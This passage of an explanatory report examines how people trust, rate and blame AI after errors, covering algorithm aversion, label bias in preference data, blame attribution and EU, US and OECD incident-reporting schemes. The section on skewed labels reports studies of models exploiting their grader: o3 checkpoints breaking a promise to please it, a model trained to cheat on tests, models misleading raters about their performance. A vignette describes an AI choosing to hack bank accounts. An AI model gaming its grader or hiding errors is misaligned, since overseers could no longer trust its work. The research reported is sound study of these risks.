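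The demand for personal treatment is a similarly limited explanation. Participants thought that people were better than the model at treating MBA students individually, but they didn't think this about US states. Rejection of the model was also stronger in the MBA studies, which fits the explanation, but the model's smaller advantage in those studies could have produced the same pattern. People who had seen the model's forecasts and people who hadn't were judging the same kind of applicant, so the nature of the task can't explain the difference between the two groups.

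Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later proposed another explanation. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, they suggest that people accept the risk of a very bad human forecast for a better chance of a very good one. Someone who is paid only for an exact answer should prefer a forecaster who is sometimes perfect and sometimes wildly wrong to one who always misses by a little. This explanation may hold for some uncertain tasks, but it does not fit the airline studies, where every group thought the model was more likely than a person to produce a perfect forecast.

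Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan describe a problem of selective learning, in which people who override a machine may never see that it was right. Suppose the assistant flags 100 invoices as duplicates, and 80 of them are. The supervisor investigates only the 40 that also look suspicious to the supervisor, finds 36 duplicates, and pays the other 60 without checking, although 44 of them are duplicates too. The supervisor never learns this. The supervisor knows only that the assistant is usually right when the two of them agree, and so has no evidence that its judgment is better than their own.

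Stopping early has a similar effect. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, one new user in five will see it fail on the first try. Users who give up then keep their low opinion, while those who continue can discover how good it is. Continued use can correct too much trust, as long as the errors are visible, but too little trust can last indefinitely if it leads people to stop using the assistant.

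Selective learning probably matters a lot at work, where people often see the results of only the option they chose. It can't explain the MBA results, because participants learned the right answer after every practice forecast and could see how well the model had done. It also doesn't obviously favor people over machines, since a supervisor who ignores a colleague's advice may never find out that it was good. It would favor people if colleagues were more likely than machines to point out afterward that they had been right.

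In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo questioned the word "aversion". A person can prefer one thing without disliking the other, and participants may have thought their own way of forecasting was a better algorithm, perhaps because they knew things about people that were missing from the model. Lombrozo also suggested an explanation based on how people attribute errors. If people assume an algorithm follows simple, fixed rules, its errors show that the rules are bad, whereas a person's errors could have many causes and leave room for improvement.

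The MBA and airline studies give this idea some indirect support, because participants rated the human forecaster as better than the model at learning from mistakes. But the researchers called these ratings exploratory and did not test whether they explained anyone's choice. The belief that algorithms can't learn still plausibly contributes to algorithm aversion, and the later experiments by Reich and colleagues are better evidence for it. The rival explanations account for some of the aversion in these studies, but none accounts for all of it.

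### Language models and errors nobody notices

There is much less evidence about reliance on language models after an error. Su (2026), in *When Errors Cut Both Ways*, studied a related system, an AI tool that helped people spot deceptive restaurant reviews. The tool was wrong 10%, 20% or 30% of the time, depending on the group. In some groups it only missed deceptive reviews, while in others it also flagged honest ones. Trust fell further when the tool made more errors and when it made both kinds, but none of these effects was statistically significant, since the study had only 51 participants, split into six groups of eight or nine. The study also had no human adviser for comparison.

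In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people bid for the use of an AI drawing tool, and their bids kept falling as the number of errors rose. This suggests a gradual response. If most people expected perfection and gave up on a system at its first mistake, the average bid would have been low after one error and changed little after that.

A language model's errors are also often harder to see than those of the forecasting models. In the MBA study, the right answer appeared beside every practice forecast. A chatbot's user usually sees a fluent answer and nothing to compare it with. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. That willingness can easily become overreliance, as it did when the wrong labels in the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues were hard to spot. The supervisor may therefore reject the assistant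 for swapping two digits, which anyone can check against the invoice, but accept a mistaken summary of a contract that nobody has read.

People can rely too much on a machine even when its failure would be obvious to anyone watching. Prahl describes two fatal crashes of Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. Preliminary reports indicated that neither driver had their hands on the wheel, despite numerous warnings, and that both would have had time to react if they had been alert. Perhaps the system had performed well for so long that checking it seemed unnecessary. Two accidents can't show how common this is, but they do show that aversion after errors and complacency before them can both be dangerous.

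The better AI gets, the more people lose by distrusting it. In the first MBA study, participants who relied on themselves instead of the model gave up about 22% of the average bonus they would have earned by using it. In the larger airline study, where the model made about half as much error as participants, they gave up about 40%. Current AI systems outperform people at far more tasks than the statistical models of 2015 did. Even the older ChatGPT 3.5 beat the average person on the math problems in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, and someone who insisted on a person's answers after seeing it fail would have got nearly twice as many wrong.

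## Does the belief that an AI made something skew preference labels?

People tend to favor a text when they believe a person wrote it. This probably has little effect on most preference labels, because raters usually compare two AI answers. Believing that an AI wrote something matters more when raters compare AI output with human work, or if the belief makes one kind of error look worse than it is.

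### Swapping the labels

One of the most direct experiments used *Exercises in Style*, a book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the story of a minor quarrel on a bus in 99 ways, including as a sonnet, a dream and a piece of science fiction. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the basic story in the same 30 styles. They recruited 556 people online, who each read five pairs of texts and chose the text from each pair that better matched the intended style.

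The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first saw no information about authorship and no mention of AI. The second saw the two texts correctly labeled, one as Queneau's and the other as GPT-4's. The third saw the same labels swapped.

Participants chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time when they saw no labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. All three groups read the same texts, so the 13.7-percentage-point difference between true and swapped labels must come from the labels.

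Some of this bias may come from deference to Queneau's reputation rather than a preference for human work, because the human label named him, a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin found much the same bias when they repeated the experiment with plainer labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored"), but they tested these labels only on AI judges. Literary style is also a matter of taste, whereas people who rate chatbots often have facts or instructions to check an answer against.

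The AI judges were 13 language models that did the same task, and the labels affected them much more than they affected people. They chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The reasons they gave also tended to change with the labels. For the version in Cockney dialect, one model praised the heavy phonetic spelling when the text was labelled as Queneau's, while others called the same text caricatured or nearly incomprehensible when it was labelled as AI-written. In a second study with 14 models, swapping the labels reversed the model's choice in about a third of cases.

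Developers sometimes use AI judges instead of human raters, so the models' bias could affect preference labels too. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed the bias from human writing and from training on human preferences. Their experiments don't test this explanation, and it doesn't obviously explain why the models' bias was 2.5 times as large as people's.

### How large is the label effect?

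To say what such a bias would do to training, we need a way to turn choices into scores. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each output a reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

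If the rewards are equal, each output wins half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Conversely, the difference in rewards equals the log-odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing.

In Queneau's case, let d be how much better GPT-4's texts are than the human ones, ignoring labels. Let b be the advantage a text gains from carrying the human label when its rival carries the AI label. With true labels this advantage counts against GPT-4's text, and with swapped labels it counts in its favor:

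True labels: d − b = ln(0.478 / 0.522) = −0.09

Swapped labels: d + b = ln(0.615 / 0.385) = 0.47

The label effect b is half the difference between these two numbers, or about 0.28. The quality difference d is their average, about 0.19, so GPT-4's texts should win about 55% of the time without labels. The measured figure was 55.3%, so the simple model fits well.

The same calculation works for an earlier experiment on more everyday writing. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to compare human and AI texts in three tasks: rephrasing encyclopedia introductions, summarizing news articles and arguing for a position. They collected 16,200 judgments. The table shows how often people (or, in the second row, AI judges) chose the AI's text. The last two columns are calculated from the figures for true and swapped labels.

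| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Label effect (b) | Implied rate without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queneau's styles, people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 0.28 | 54.7% |
| Queneau's styles, AI judges | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 0.72 | 46.5% |
| Rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 0.69 | 52.0% |
| News summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 0.81 | 59.2% |
| Persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 0.67 | 52.6% |

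The label effect in these everyday tasks was more than twice as large as in the Queneau experiment, even though the human authors were not famous, so reputation can't be the whole explanation. The study's headline figure, a preference of over 30% for human labels, is a relative increase. In the rephrasing task, the share of people choosing the human text rose from 48.8% without labels to 64.8% with true labels, a gain of 16 percentage points, or about a third of the original share.

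The fit is worst for news summaries, where the AI's text won 55% of the time without labels instead of the implied 59%. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues asked people in the unlabeled condition to guess which text was human before choosing. For summaries, 57% of the guesses were right. If people treated their guesses exactly like labels, 57% would have chosen as if they saw true labels and 43% as if they saw swapped ones. The AI's text would then have won 55% of the time, as it did. This match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a rater's own guess may affect a choice much as a label does.

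### When the penalty cancels

Zhu and colleagues suggest that this bias could affect RLHF, because developers may end up training models on feedback that favors whatever seems human. They did not test this, and the Bradley–Terry model gives a reason to doubt it for the usual kind of comparison. Suppose raters take the same amount b off everything made by AI. When both answers come from AI, the difference between them is:

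(r_A − b) − (r_B − b) = r_A − r_B

If a rater marks down both answers equally for being AI-made, the penalty cancels out and each answer wins as often as it would have without it, so a rater could dislike AI intensely and still produce good labels.

When only one of the two answers comes from AI, the penalty applies to that answer alone and doesn't cancel. With a label effect of 0.28, an AI answer exactly as good as a human one would win only 43% of the time, and with the effect in the rephrasing task, about a third of the time. A developer comparing its model's writing with that of professionals would therefore get a misleading result if raters knew who had written what.

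A bias against AI also doesn't cancel out when raters score answers one at a time. It would lower all of the AI's scores by the same amount, so their ranking wouldn't change, but fewer answers would reach a fixed pass mark. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 participants rated advice written by people or by a language model, under either a human or an AI label. The AI label lowered the average quality rating from 3.91 to 3.60. Regardless of label, the language model's advice was rated higher than human advice, averaging 4.05 compared with 3.46. If the two effects simply add up, accurate labels would cut the model's lead by about half.

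This penalty may depend on whether people think they are seeing a mix of human and AI writing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read identical Airbnb profiles labeled as written by a person or an AI. The AI label lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix. Raters who know that every answer comes from AI might therefore apply no penalty, even when scoring answers separately. The advice experiment is some evidence against this, because each participant saw only one label and the AI label still lowered ratings.

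Other recent experiments found smaller or narrower effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found limited effects beyond perceived accuracy. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found that the named author had no reliable effect on ratings of short fiction. Their 254 American participants each read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The story was credited to "J. Taylor", to Claude, or to no one. On a 7-point scale that combined creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend the story, the average was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none.

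This result is weaker evidence against a penalty than it may seem. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.6 points for the difference between the human and AI labels, so the effect could be as large as the one on advice. Participants clearly noticed the labels, since they thought the story took 148 minutes to write when it carried the human name and 6 minutes when it carried Claude's. Those with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name, while those with a high opinion showed little or no penalty. Some people may therefore penalize the AI label even though the average difference is close to zero.

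If that is also true of raters, it shouldn't affect comparisons between two AI answers, because each rater would mark both answers down by the same amount. It could affect scores given one at a time, since an answer rated by someone who dislikes AI would get a lower score than an equally good answer rated by an enthusiast.

### Hiding the source

Even when mixed comparisons hide who wrote what, people form their own beliefs about it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a person or an AI, and also named their favorite. They judged their favorite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other respondents judged the same pictures to be human-made only 54.6% of the time. After allowing for differences between people and between pictures, respondents were 22.1 percentage points more likely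 to judge a picture human-made if it was their favorite. The pattern was similar for AI-made pictures.

The link between liking a picture and thinking a person made it could run either way. If people like a picture more because they think a person made it, the belief distorts their preference labels, even when nothing tells them who made the picture. If they think a person made it because they like it, the belief follows the preference and doesn't distort it. Chen and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before judging who had written them. A poem rated one point higher on a 7-point scale was 11.5 percentage points more likely to be judged human-written. The link therefore appears even when people rate a poem before stating a belief about its author, though they may have already formed one while reading. Because the data are correlational, they can't show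 which way the influence runs.

Raters who work on chatbots generally know that both answers come from AI, so they are less likely to guess wrong about who wrote them. But one answer might still sound more mechanical to a rater than the other. If raters penalize answers for sounding artificial, they would mark that one down more, and training would push the model toward sounding human whether or not this makes its answers better.

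### Errors that look like fixed faults

A penalty on certain errors is harder to get rid of. Suppose a rater compares two AI-written summaries of the quarterly report. Summary A is more thorough but swaps two digits in a total, while B is thinner and has no visible mistakes. Suppose that A deserves a reward of 1.0, after a fair deduction for the slip, and B deserves 0.6. A should then win 60% of the time:

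σ(1.0 − 0.6) = σ(0.4) = 60%

Now suppose that raters see the swapped digits as a sign that the AI can't handle numbers, and take off another 0.8. A's reward falls to 0.2, and it wins only 40% of the time:

σ(0.2 − 0.6) = σ(−0.4) = 40%

Both summaries come from AI, but only A contains the slip, so this penalty doesn't cancel out. If the extra penalty were above 0.4, the reward model would learn that B is better, and collecting more labels from the same raters would only make that result more certain. Careless mistakes by raters are much less harmful. If raters pressed the wrong button 10% of the time, A would win 58% of comparisons instead of 60%, and the reward model would still learn that A is better.

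Some extra deductions are justified. A rater who finds one wrong total in a summary has some reason to doubt its other figures, especially ones that are hard to check, and can mark the summary down for that doubt. But the label shouldn't reflect an expectation that the AI will make the same error next month. If the fault is real, it will appear in other answers, and raters will mark those down when they see them, so errors deducted in advance would be counted twice in training.

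The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, and the evidence for any such penalty is mixed. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 people rate the logic of 32 news comments on a 5-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Each participant saw all the comments under the same source label, or with no label. Sound comments averaged 3.84 overall and got similar ratings whatever the label, but ratings of flawed comments varied with the label.

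| Source label | Average rating of flawed comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

A fallacy therefore lowered a comment's rating by about 1.3 points under the AI label but only about 0.5 under the human one. Comments with no label were rated slightly lower than those labelled as AI, so the gap seems to come from leniency toward humans rather than the extra penalty on AI described in the example. The harsher ratings were also more accurate, because the comments really were illogical. Participants who thought they were reading human comments, or human comments with AI assistance, also spent less time on the task, so they may have read less critically.

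In this study, the labels made little difference to AI judges, unlike in the Queneau experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a judge in both, so differences between models don't fully explain the different results. Judges in the Queneau experiment saw a human label and an AI label side by side and had to choose, which may have made authorship harder to ignore than in this study, where judges rated one comment at a time.

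The Queneau experiment also included one plain mistake. One of the 30 styles bans the letter "e", but GPT-4's version used it nine times. Among participants who saw the true labels, 12 of 31 still chose that version. Among those who thought Queneau had written it, only 6 of 33 did. These groups are so small that the difference could easily be chance, but if anything, people were less forgiving of the broken rule when they blamed a person, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they judged AI errors more harshly.

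A study of train safety bears more directly on which errors annoy people. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed 33 people 48 short sequences of images from railway tracks. A simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected, and participants rated how well it had done its job from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95.0 when the AI found everyone. It fell about 29 points, to 66.2, when the AI missed people who were relatively hard to see, and about 12 more, to 53.9, when it missed people in plain sight.

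Müller warns that those 12 points may be reasonable. People who are hard to see are often far away, so the train might still have time to brake. In many of the obvious misses, the AI also stopped detecting somebody it had already found. This makes the ratings poor evidence of a belief in fixed faults, since a system that detected a person a moment earlier is able to detect that person. There was also no human lookout for comparison, and one who overlooked somebody in plain sight might have lost just as many points.

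Participants in the experiment learned from an instruction video that the AI could not judge danger and only had to detect people, but they took danger into account anyway. When the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks just ahead, its average rating was 36.3, compared with 81.9 when the person was far away and off the tracks. Raters may therefore apply their own standard even when the instructions give them a different one.

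Participants were also harsher when they gave one rating for a whole sequence than when they rated each image in it. For the obvious misses, the average rating was 53.9 for whole sequences and 69.0 for separate images. A preference label is also a single verdict on a whole answer, so one glaring slip might count for more than it would if raters judged each paragraph separately. But evidence that an error lowers a rating doesn't show that it changes a choice. In the experiment with the AI drawing tool, errors on easy diagrams did not significantly reduce what people would pay to use it.

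None of the studies discussed here measured both what raters thought had caused an error and which output they preferred. Müller came closest, by asking participants to explain each rating in writing. Most explanations were about whether the AI had found or missed people, and fewer than 2% included inferences about what it could or couldn't do. This might mean that people rarely think about causes when they rate an AI, but Müller didn't ask about causes, and people may not write down everything they think.

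A better test would show raters pairs of AI answers in which one answer contains a visible mistake. Some raters would learn that the model made the same mistake every time it tried the task, and others that it made the mistake once in 20 attempts. Both groups would see the same answers, so if the first group rejected the faulty one more often, their belief that the mistake recurs must have affected their labels. Asking raters what they believed only after they had chosen would be less convincing, because they might decide that the model always makes the mistake to justify their choice.

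### What a model learns from skewed labels

If preference labels are skewed, a model trained on them will learn to please the raters instead of giving the best answers. In the example with the two summaries, it would learn to write like B.

The problem could be worse if the model also learns to work out what its grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for this in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

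It is hard to tell whether a model is trying to please its grader or its developer when the same behavior would please both. The researchers therefore trained the model to believe that the two favor different behavior. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

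| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later checkpoint was much more sensitive to the grader's apparent preference. In tests of coding style, later checkpoints were also more likely to follow the grader's preference over those of users and developers. Another result suggests that exploiting one grader can spread to others. An open-weight OpenAI model trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

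The graders in these experiments were automated programs that score code, so the results are not direct evidence about human raters. But a reward model is also an automated grader, and it inherits any bias in the preference labels. If it had learned to penalize visible mistakes more heavily, a model that predicted this could raise its score by checking its sums more carefully, which would be welcome. It could also leave out totals that readers can check, or word a doubtful figure so that any error is harder to notice.

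There is some evidence that models can get good ratings in this second way. Lang and Forré, who propose modeling what raters believe about an AI's behavior, cite a 2024 study in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into thinking the models had done better on questions and programming tasks than they had. A rater who punishes obvious slips heavily but can't see subtler errors may teach the model to make the subtler ones.

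## Who is blamed when an AI errs, and what do incident reports record?

People tend to blame an AI less than they would blame a person for the same error, but they are also less willing to keep using it. When a person and an AI share a task, much of the blame goes to the person. These tendencies could distort incident reports, which often have to give a cause.

### Less blame, but less patience

Renier and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that blame and willingness to rely on a system do not always change together. In their experiment about the man wrongly turned down for a job or a mortgage, the 709 participants in the main analysis rated their reactions on 5-point scales.

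| Reaction | Algorithm's error | Person's error |
|---|---|---|
| The error is acceptable | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Blame | 3.38 | 3.81 |
| Accountability | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Forgiveness | 2.47 | 2.75 |
| Improve the algorithm, or train the person | 4.64 | 4.17 |
| Stop using the algorithm, or fire the person | 3.38 | 2.44 |

The largest difference is in the last row, but firing someone takes away their livelihood and dropping software does no comparable harm, so people might be readier to drop the algorithm even if they expected it to make no more mistakes than the person. A fairer question would have been whether the person or the algorithm should handle the next application.

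Participants blamed the algorithm less but also forgave it less. This may be because forgiveness makes sense only for someone who could have acted differently. A participant who thinks of the algorithm as a tool might disagree that it "should be forgiven" without being especially angry at it.

Participants also estimated how often the decision-maker made such mistakes. These estimates correlated only weakly with blame (0.19) and with wanting to stop using the algorithm or fire the person (0.23), accounting for about 4% and 5% of the variation, respectively. How much someone blames an AI is therefore a poor guide to how many errors they expect from it. Renier and colleagues did not report whether people expected more errors from the algorithm than from the person.

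People may also judge an AI's failure more harshly for one reason and more leniently for another. Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, gave 541 American adults a story about a patient who died after brain surgery or a lawsuit that the reader lost. The surgeon or jury was either human or an AI robot. On a 5-point scale, participants gave the outcome an average fairness rating of 2.28 when an AI was responsible and 2.72 when people were, a difference of −0.44. A mediation analysis divides this into three parts:

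−0.44 = −0.10 (less consistent) + 0.03 (less control) − 0.37 (everything else)

Participants thought the AI had performed less consistently than the human surgeon, which made the outcome seem less fair. But they also thought the AI had less control over the outcome, which made the outcome seem slightly fairer. The two effects work in opposite directions, as Jones-Jang and Park predicted, but both are small, and they leave about five-sixths of the difference in perceived fairness unexplained. One possible explanation for the rest is that the story described the human surgeon as a Harvard-trained veteran but gave the robot surgeon no credentials.

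This study also uses "consistent" in a sense quite different from having a fixed fault. A robot that failed at every operation of a certain kind would be perfectly consistent. Participants read about only one case, which, as Jones-Jang and Park acknowledge, made consistency hard to judge. They may instead have been rating how far the robot fell short of their expectations.

A second experiment, with 599 people, varied those expectations. Participants imagined losing a court case or being turned down for a job after experts had put their chance of success at either 97% or 50%. They judged the AI's decision less fair than the human's mainly when success had seemed almost certain. Jones-Jang and Park take this as support for the perfect automation schema. But the percentages described the participant's chances rather than the AI's reliability. Turning down a candidate with a 97% chance looks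 more like a mistake than turning down one with a 50% chance, so the result might mean only that people are harder on an AI when it is clearly wrong.

Studies disagree on whether people feel worse after an AI's error or a human's. Renier and colleagues found slightly stronger negative feelings after the algorithm's error, and Prahl and Van Swol found no difference. In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong (2025) found stronger negative emotions after human errors among 250 participants. Anger is therefore an unreliable sign of how people have explained an error.

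### The person beside the machine

Renier and colleagues told participants who was at fault. Real incidents often involve both a person and a machine, and the experiments on shared work suggest the person then gets more of the blame.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) had participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved, participants blamed the backup, and it mattered little whether the backup was human. When the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, both were at fault. In this case, the first study's 786 participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale of blame and responsibility.

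This difference came largely from leniency toward the machine. A machine acting as the main driver got an average rating of 68 when its backup was another machine but 57 when its backup was a human, although it behaved identically in both cases. The size of the human–machine difference is less certain than its direction. In the largest of the five studies, with 2,000 participants, it was under 3 points.

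The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described something similar in case histories. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a failure and protecting the technology's reputation, even when the operator had little control over what happened. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the mistakes of the operators or pilots than on the systems that had given them confusing information or suddenly handed them control.

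Case histories like these can't show how much blame the same people would have received without the automation. Awad and Levine's experiments allow that comparison, but they mostly show the machine's share of the blame falling. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that the human's share rises. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member bank team that had, for example, discriminated against loan applicants. The story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants rated the human 7 to 14 points (out of 100) more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person.

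This happened even when the mistake was a minor filing error, and even when participants imagined that they were the human, although people usually prefer to shift blame away from themselves. The belief that the AI had less autonomy than a person helped to explain the difference statistically, but beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not. Participants could also have assumed that checking the AI was part of the employee's job, which would make it reasonable to hold the employee more responsible. The four studies were not preregistered, and all were about bank loans.

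Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that observers held people more responsible for an AI's mistake if a manual mode existed, even when nobody would have had the time or ability to use it. For example, if the assistant fills in 500 columns of the quarterly report a minute and the supervisor can reject any of them, colleagues may blame the supervisor for a wrong total that nobody could have caught at that speed. They might then send the supervisor on a training course without fixing the assistant's fault.

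### Companies and developers

People may also criticize a company less when an algorithm is at fault. In one experiment in *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021), 251 people read that Fiat Chrysler was recalling 4.8 million vehicles with a cruise control defect. Some read that an algorithm had caused the defect, and others read that employees had. Participants held the algorithm less responsible than the employees (4.53 compared with 5.11 on a 7-point scale) and had a slightly better opinion of the company when the algorithm was at fault (4.59 compared with 4.17).

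In another of the experiments, a company had raised funds for the World Health Organization with an advertisement that called Covid-19 "the Chinese Virus". The 157 participants could donate part of their $1.50 payment through the company. They gave 21 cents on average if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had.

This leniency probably doesn't extend to chatbots, because language models learn from data and many chatbots have names. The leniency disappeared when the algorithm had a human name ("Charles") and when the researchers described it as a machine learning algorithm. In the machine learning experiment, participants rated Twitter 4.76 after an ordinary algorithm had shown users offensive tweets, but 4.21 after a machine learning algorithm had and 4.20 after employees had.

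Other studies found no such benefit for the company. Renier and colleagues' participants were equally willing to keep using the company whether an algorithm or a person had erred, and Belanche and colleagues' hotel guests tended to hold the firm responsible rather than the robot. These results are compatible because participants in each study answered a different question. A guest can hold the hotel responsible for its robot and still like the hotel, but book elsewhere next time.

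Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about the AI's developer separately. In their stories, an AI system hacks bank accounts. In the misuse version, the user tells it to. In the misalignment version, the user only asks it to "generate money quickly", and it chooses to hack. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses.

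| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, no developer mentioned | 82 | 62 | – |
| Misuse, developer ignored its own test results | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| Misalignment, no developer mentioned | 51 | 80 | – |
| Misalignment, developer did too little testing | 38 | 73 | 82 |

Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both kinds of story. Mentioning the developer lowered the user's rating in the misalignment story from 51 to 38, even though that version added that the user had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's rating did not change significantly. However, both stories said the developer had been negligent, and no version described a developer who had tested the system properly, so it is hard to know whether participants were reacting to the negligence or would have blamed any developer.

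People seem to put more blame on the human when the human was also at fault or the cause is unclear, and more on the AI when they learn that it acted on its own. This may explain why participants thought the AI was a stronger cause than the user in the misalignment story, unlike in the experiments on shared work. The misalignment story said outright that the AI had taken the initiative and that the user's request was innocent. In the stories about cars and loans, both parties had failed or nobody knew who had. When Carro and Lagnado had a human and an AI carry out the same order to hack a bank, participants rated the human 84 as a cause and the AI 62.

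The way a question is asked also affects how people assign blame. Joo found in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a humanlike mind. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants who saw the AI this way also blamed the company less, but only when they had to divide the blame among the parties rather than rate each one separately. If the total has to be 100, giving the AI ten more points means taking ten from somebody else. An incident form with space for only one cause is an extreme case, because choosing one cause excludes all the others.

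### What incident reports ask about cause

Reporting schemes differ in whether someone has to decide what caused an incident before reporting it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some recruitment and credit-scoring tools, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a "but-for" test, which counts the AI system's failure as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The cause can be indirect, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor chooses the wrong treatment as a result.

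But the draft leaves out incidents that are due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider who concludes that the doctor should have spotted the misreading might therefore decide there is nothing to report. The experiments on shared work suggest that people often explain errors this way even when, unlike the provider, they have no stake in the matter. If providers do the same, cases in which a person failed to catch an AI's error would be the most likely to go unrecorded.

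Other parts of the draft should help investigators find the real cause. Providers generally have 15 days to report, or 10 after a death, and can send an incomplete report first. They also have to warn the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the investigation, such as by updating the software or overwriting logs. This lets investigators test for a persistent fault before the system is changed.

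When the European Commission published the draft in September 2025, it expected the rules to apply from August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act through a regulation of July 8, 2026, which is set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers should therefore check the current text for the dates that apply to them.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer's first report covers the harm and the chain of events that led to it. A root-cause analysis can follow, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them and any safeguards that failed. Developers must also report related patterns, such as earlier near misses, which could show whether an error keeps happening. The Commission says that filing a report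 is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make developers more willing to name their own model as a cause.

US crash reporting avoids much of this problem at the first step because companies don't have to decide whether the automated system was to blame before they report a crash. Under an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued in 2021 and loosened in 2025, they have to report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The data therefore include crashes that the automation did nothing to cause, such as when another driver hits a stationary car from behind.

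The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm. This covers mistakes by the user as well as by the model, so an event can count as an incident without the person reporting it having to decide whose mistake it was.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, relies mainly on news coverage. If journalists focus on a distracted driver, the people who classify the incident may have little other information. One of the database's classification schemes therefore separates known technical failures from possible ones. A 2024 review by people who work on the database concluded that uncertainty about incidents, including their causes, is unavoidable.

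| Scheme | What brings an event into the record | What the record says about cause |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious harm that the AI caused, unless it was due to a user's unexpected error | The provider's investigation |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious harm involving the model | The chain of events, then a root-cause analysis |
| US, automated vehicles | A qualifying crash with the system on shortly before impact | The circumstances, without a finding of fault |
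| OECD definition | Harm from the development, use or malfunction of AI | Any of the three can qualify |
| AI Incident Database | Public reports of harm | Whatever coders can infer from those reports |

Familiar categories might also lead reporters to blame people. Malik, a technology writer, argued in an April 2026 opinion piece that incident reports developed around the ways people fail. One example was Anthropic's accidental publication of 512,000 lines of internal code, which was explained as "human error". That may be true, but it doesn't explain why one person's slip was enough to publish the code, or show whether another could.

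### One crash, four explanations

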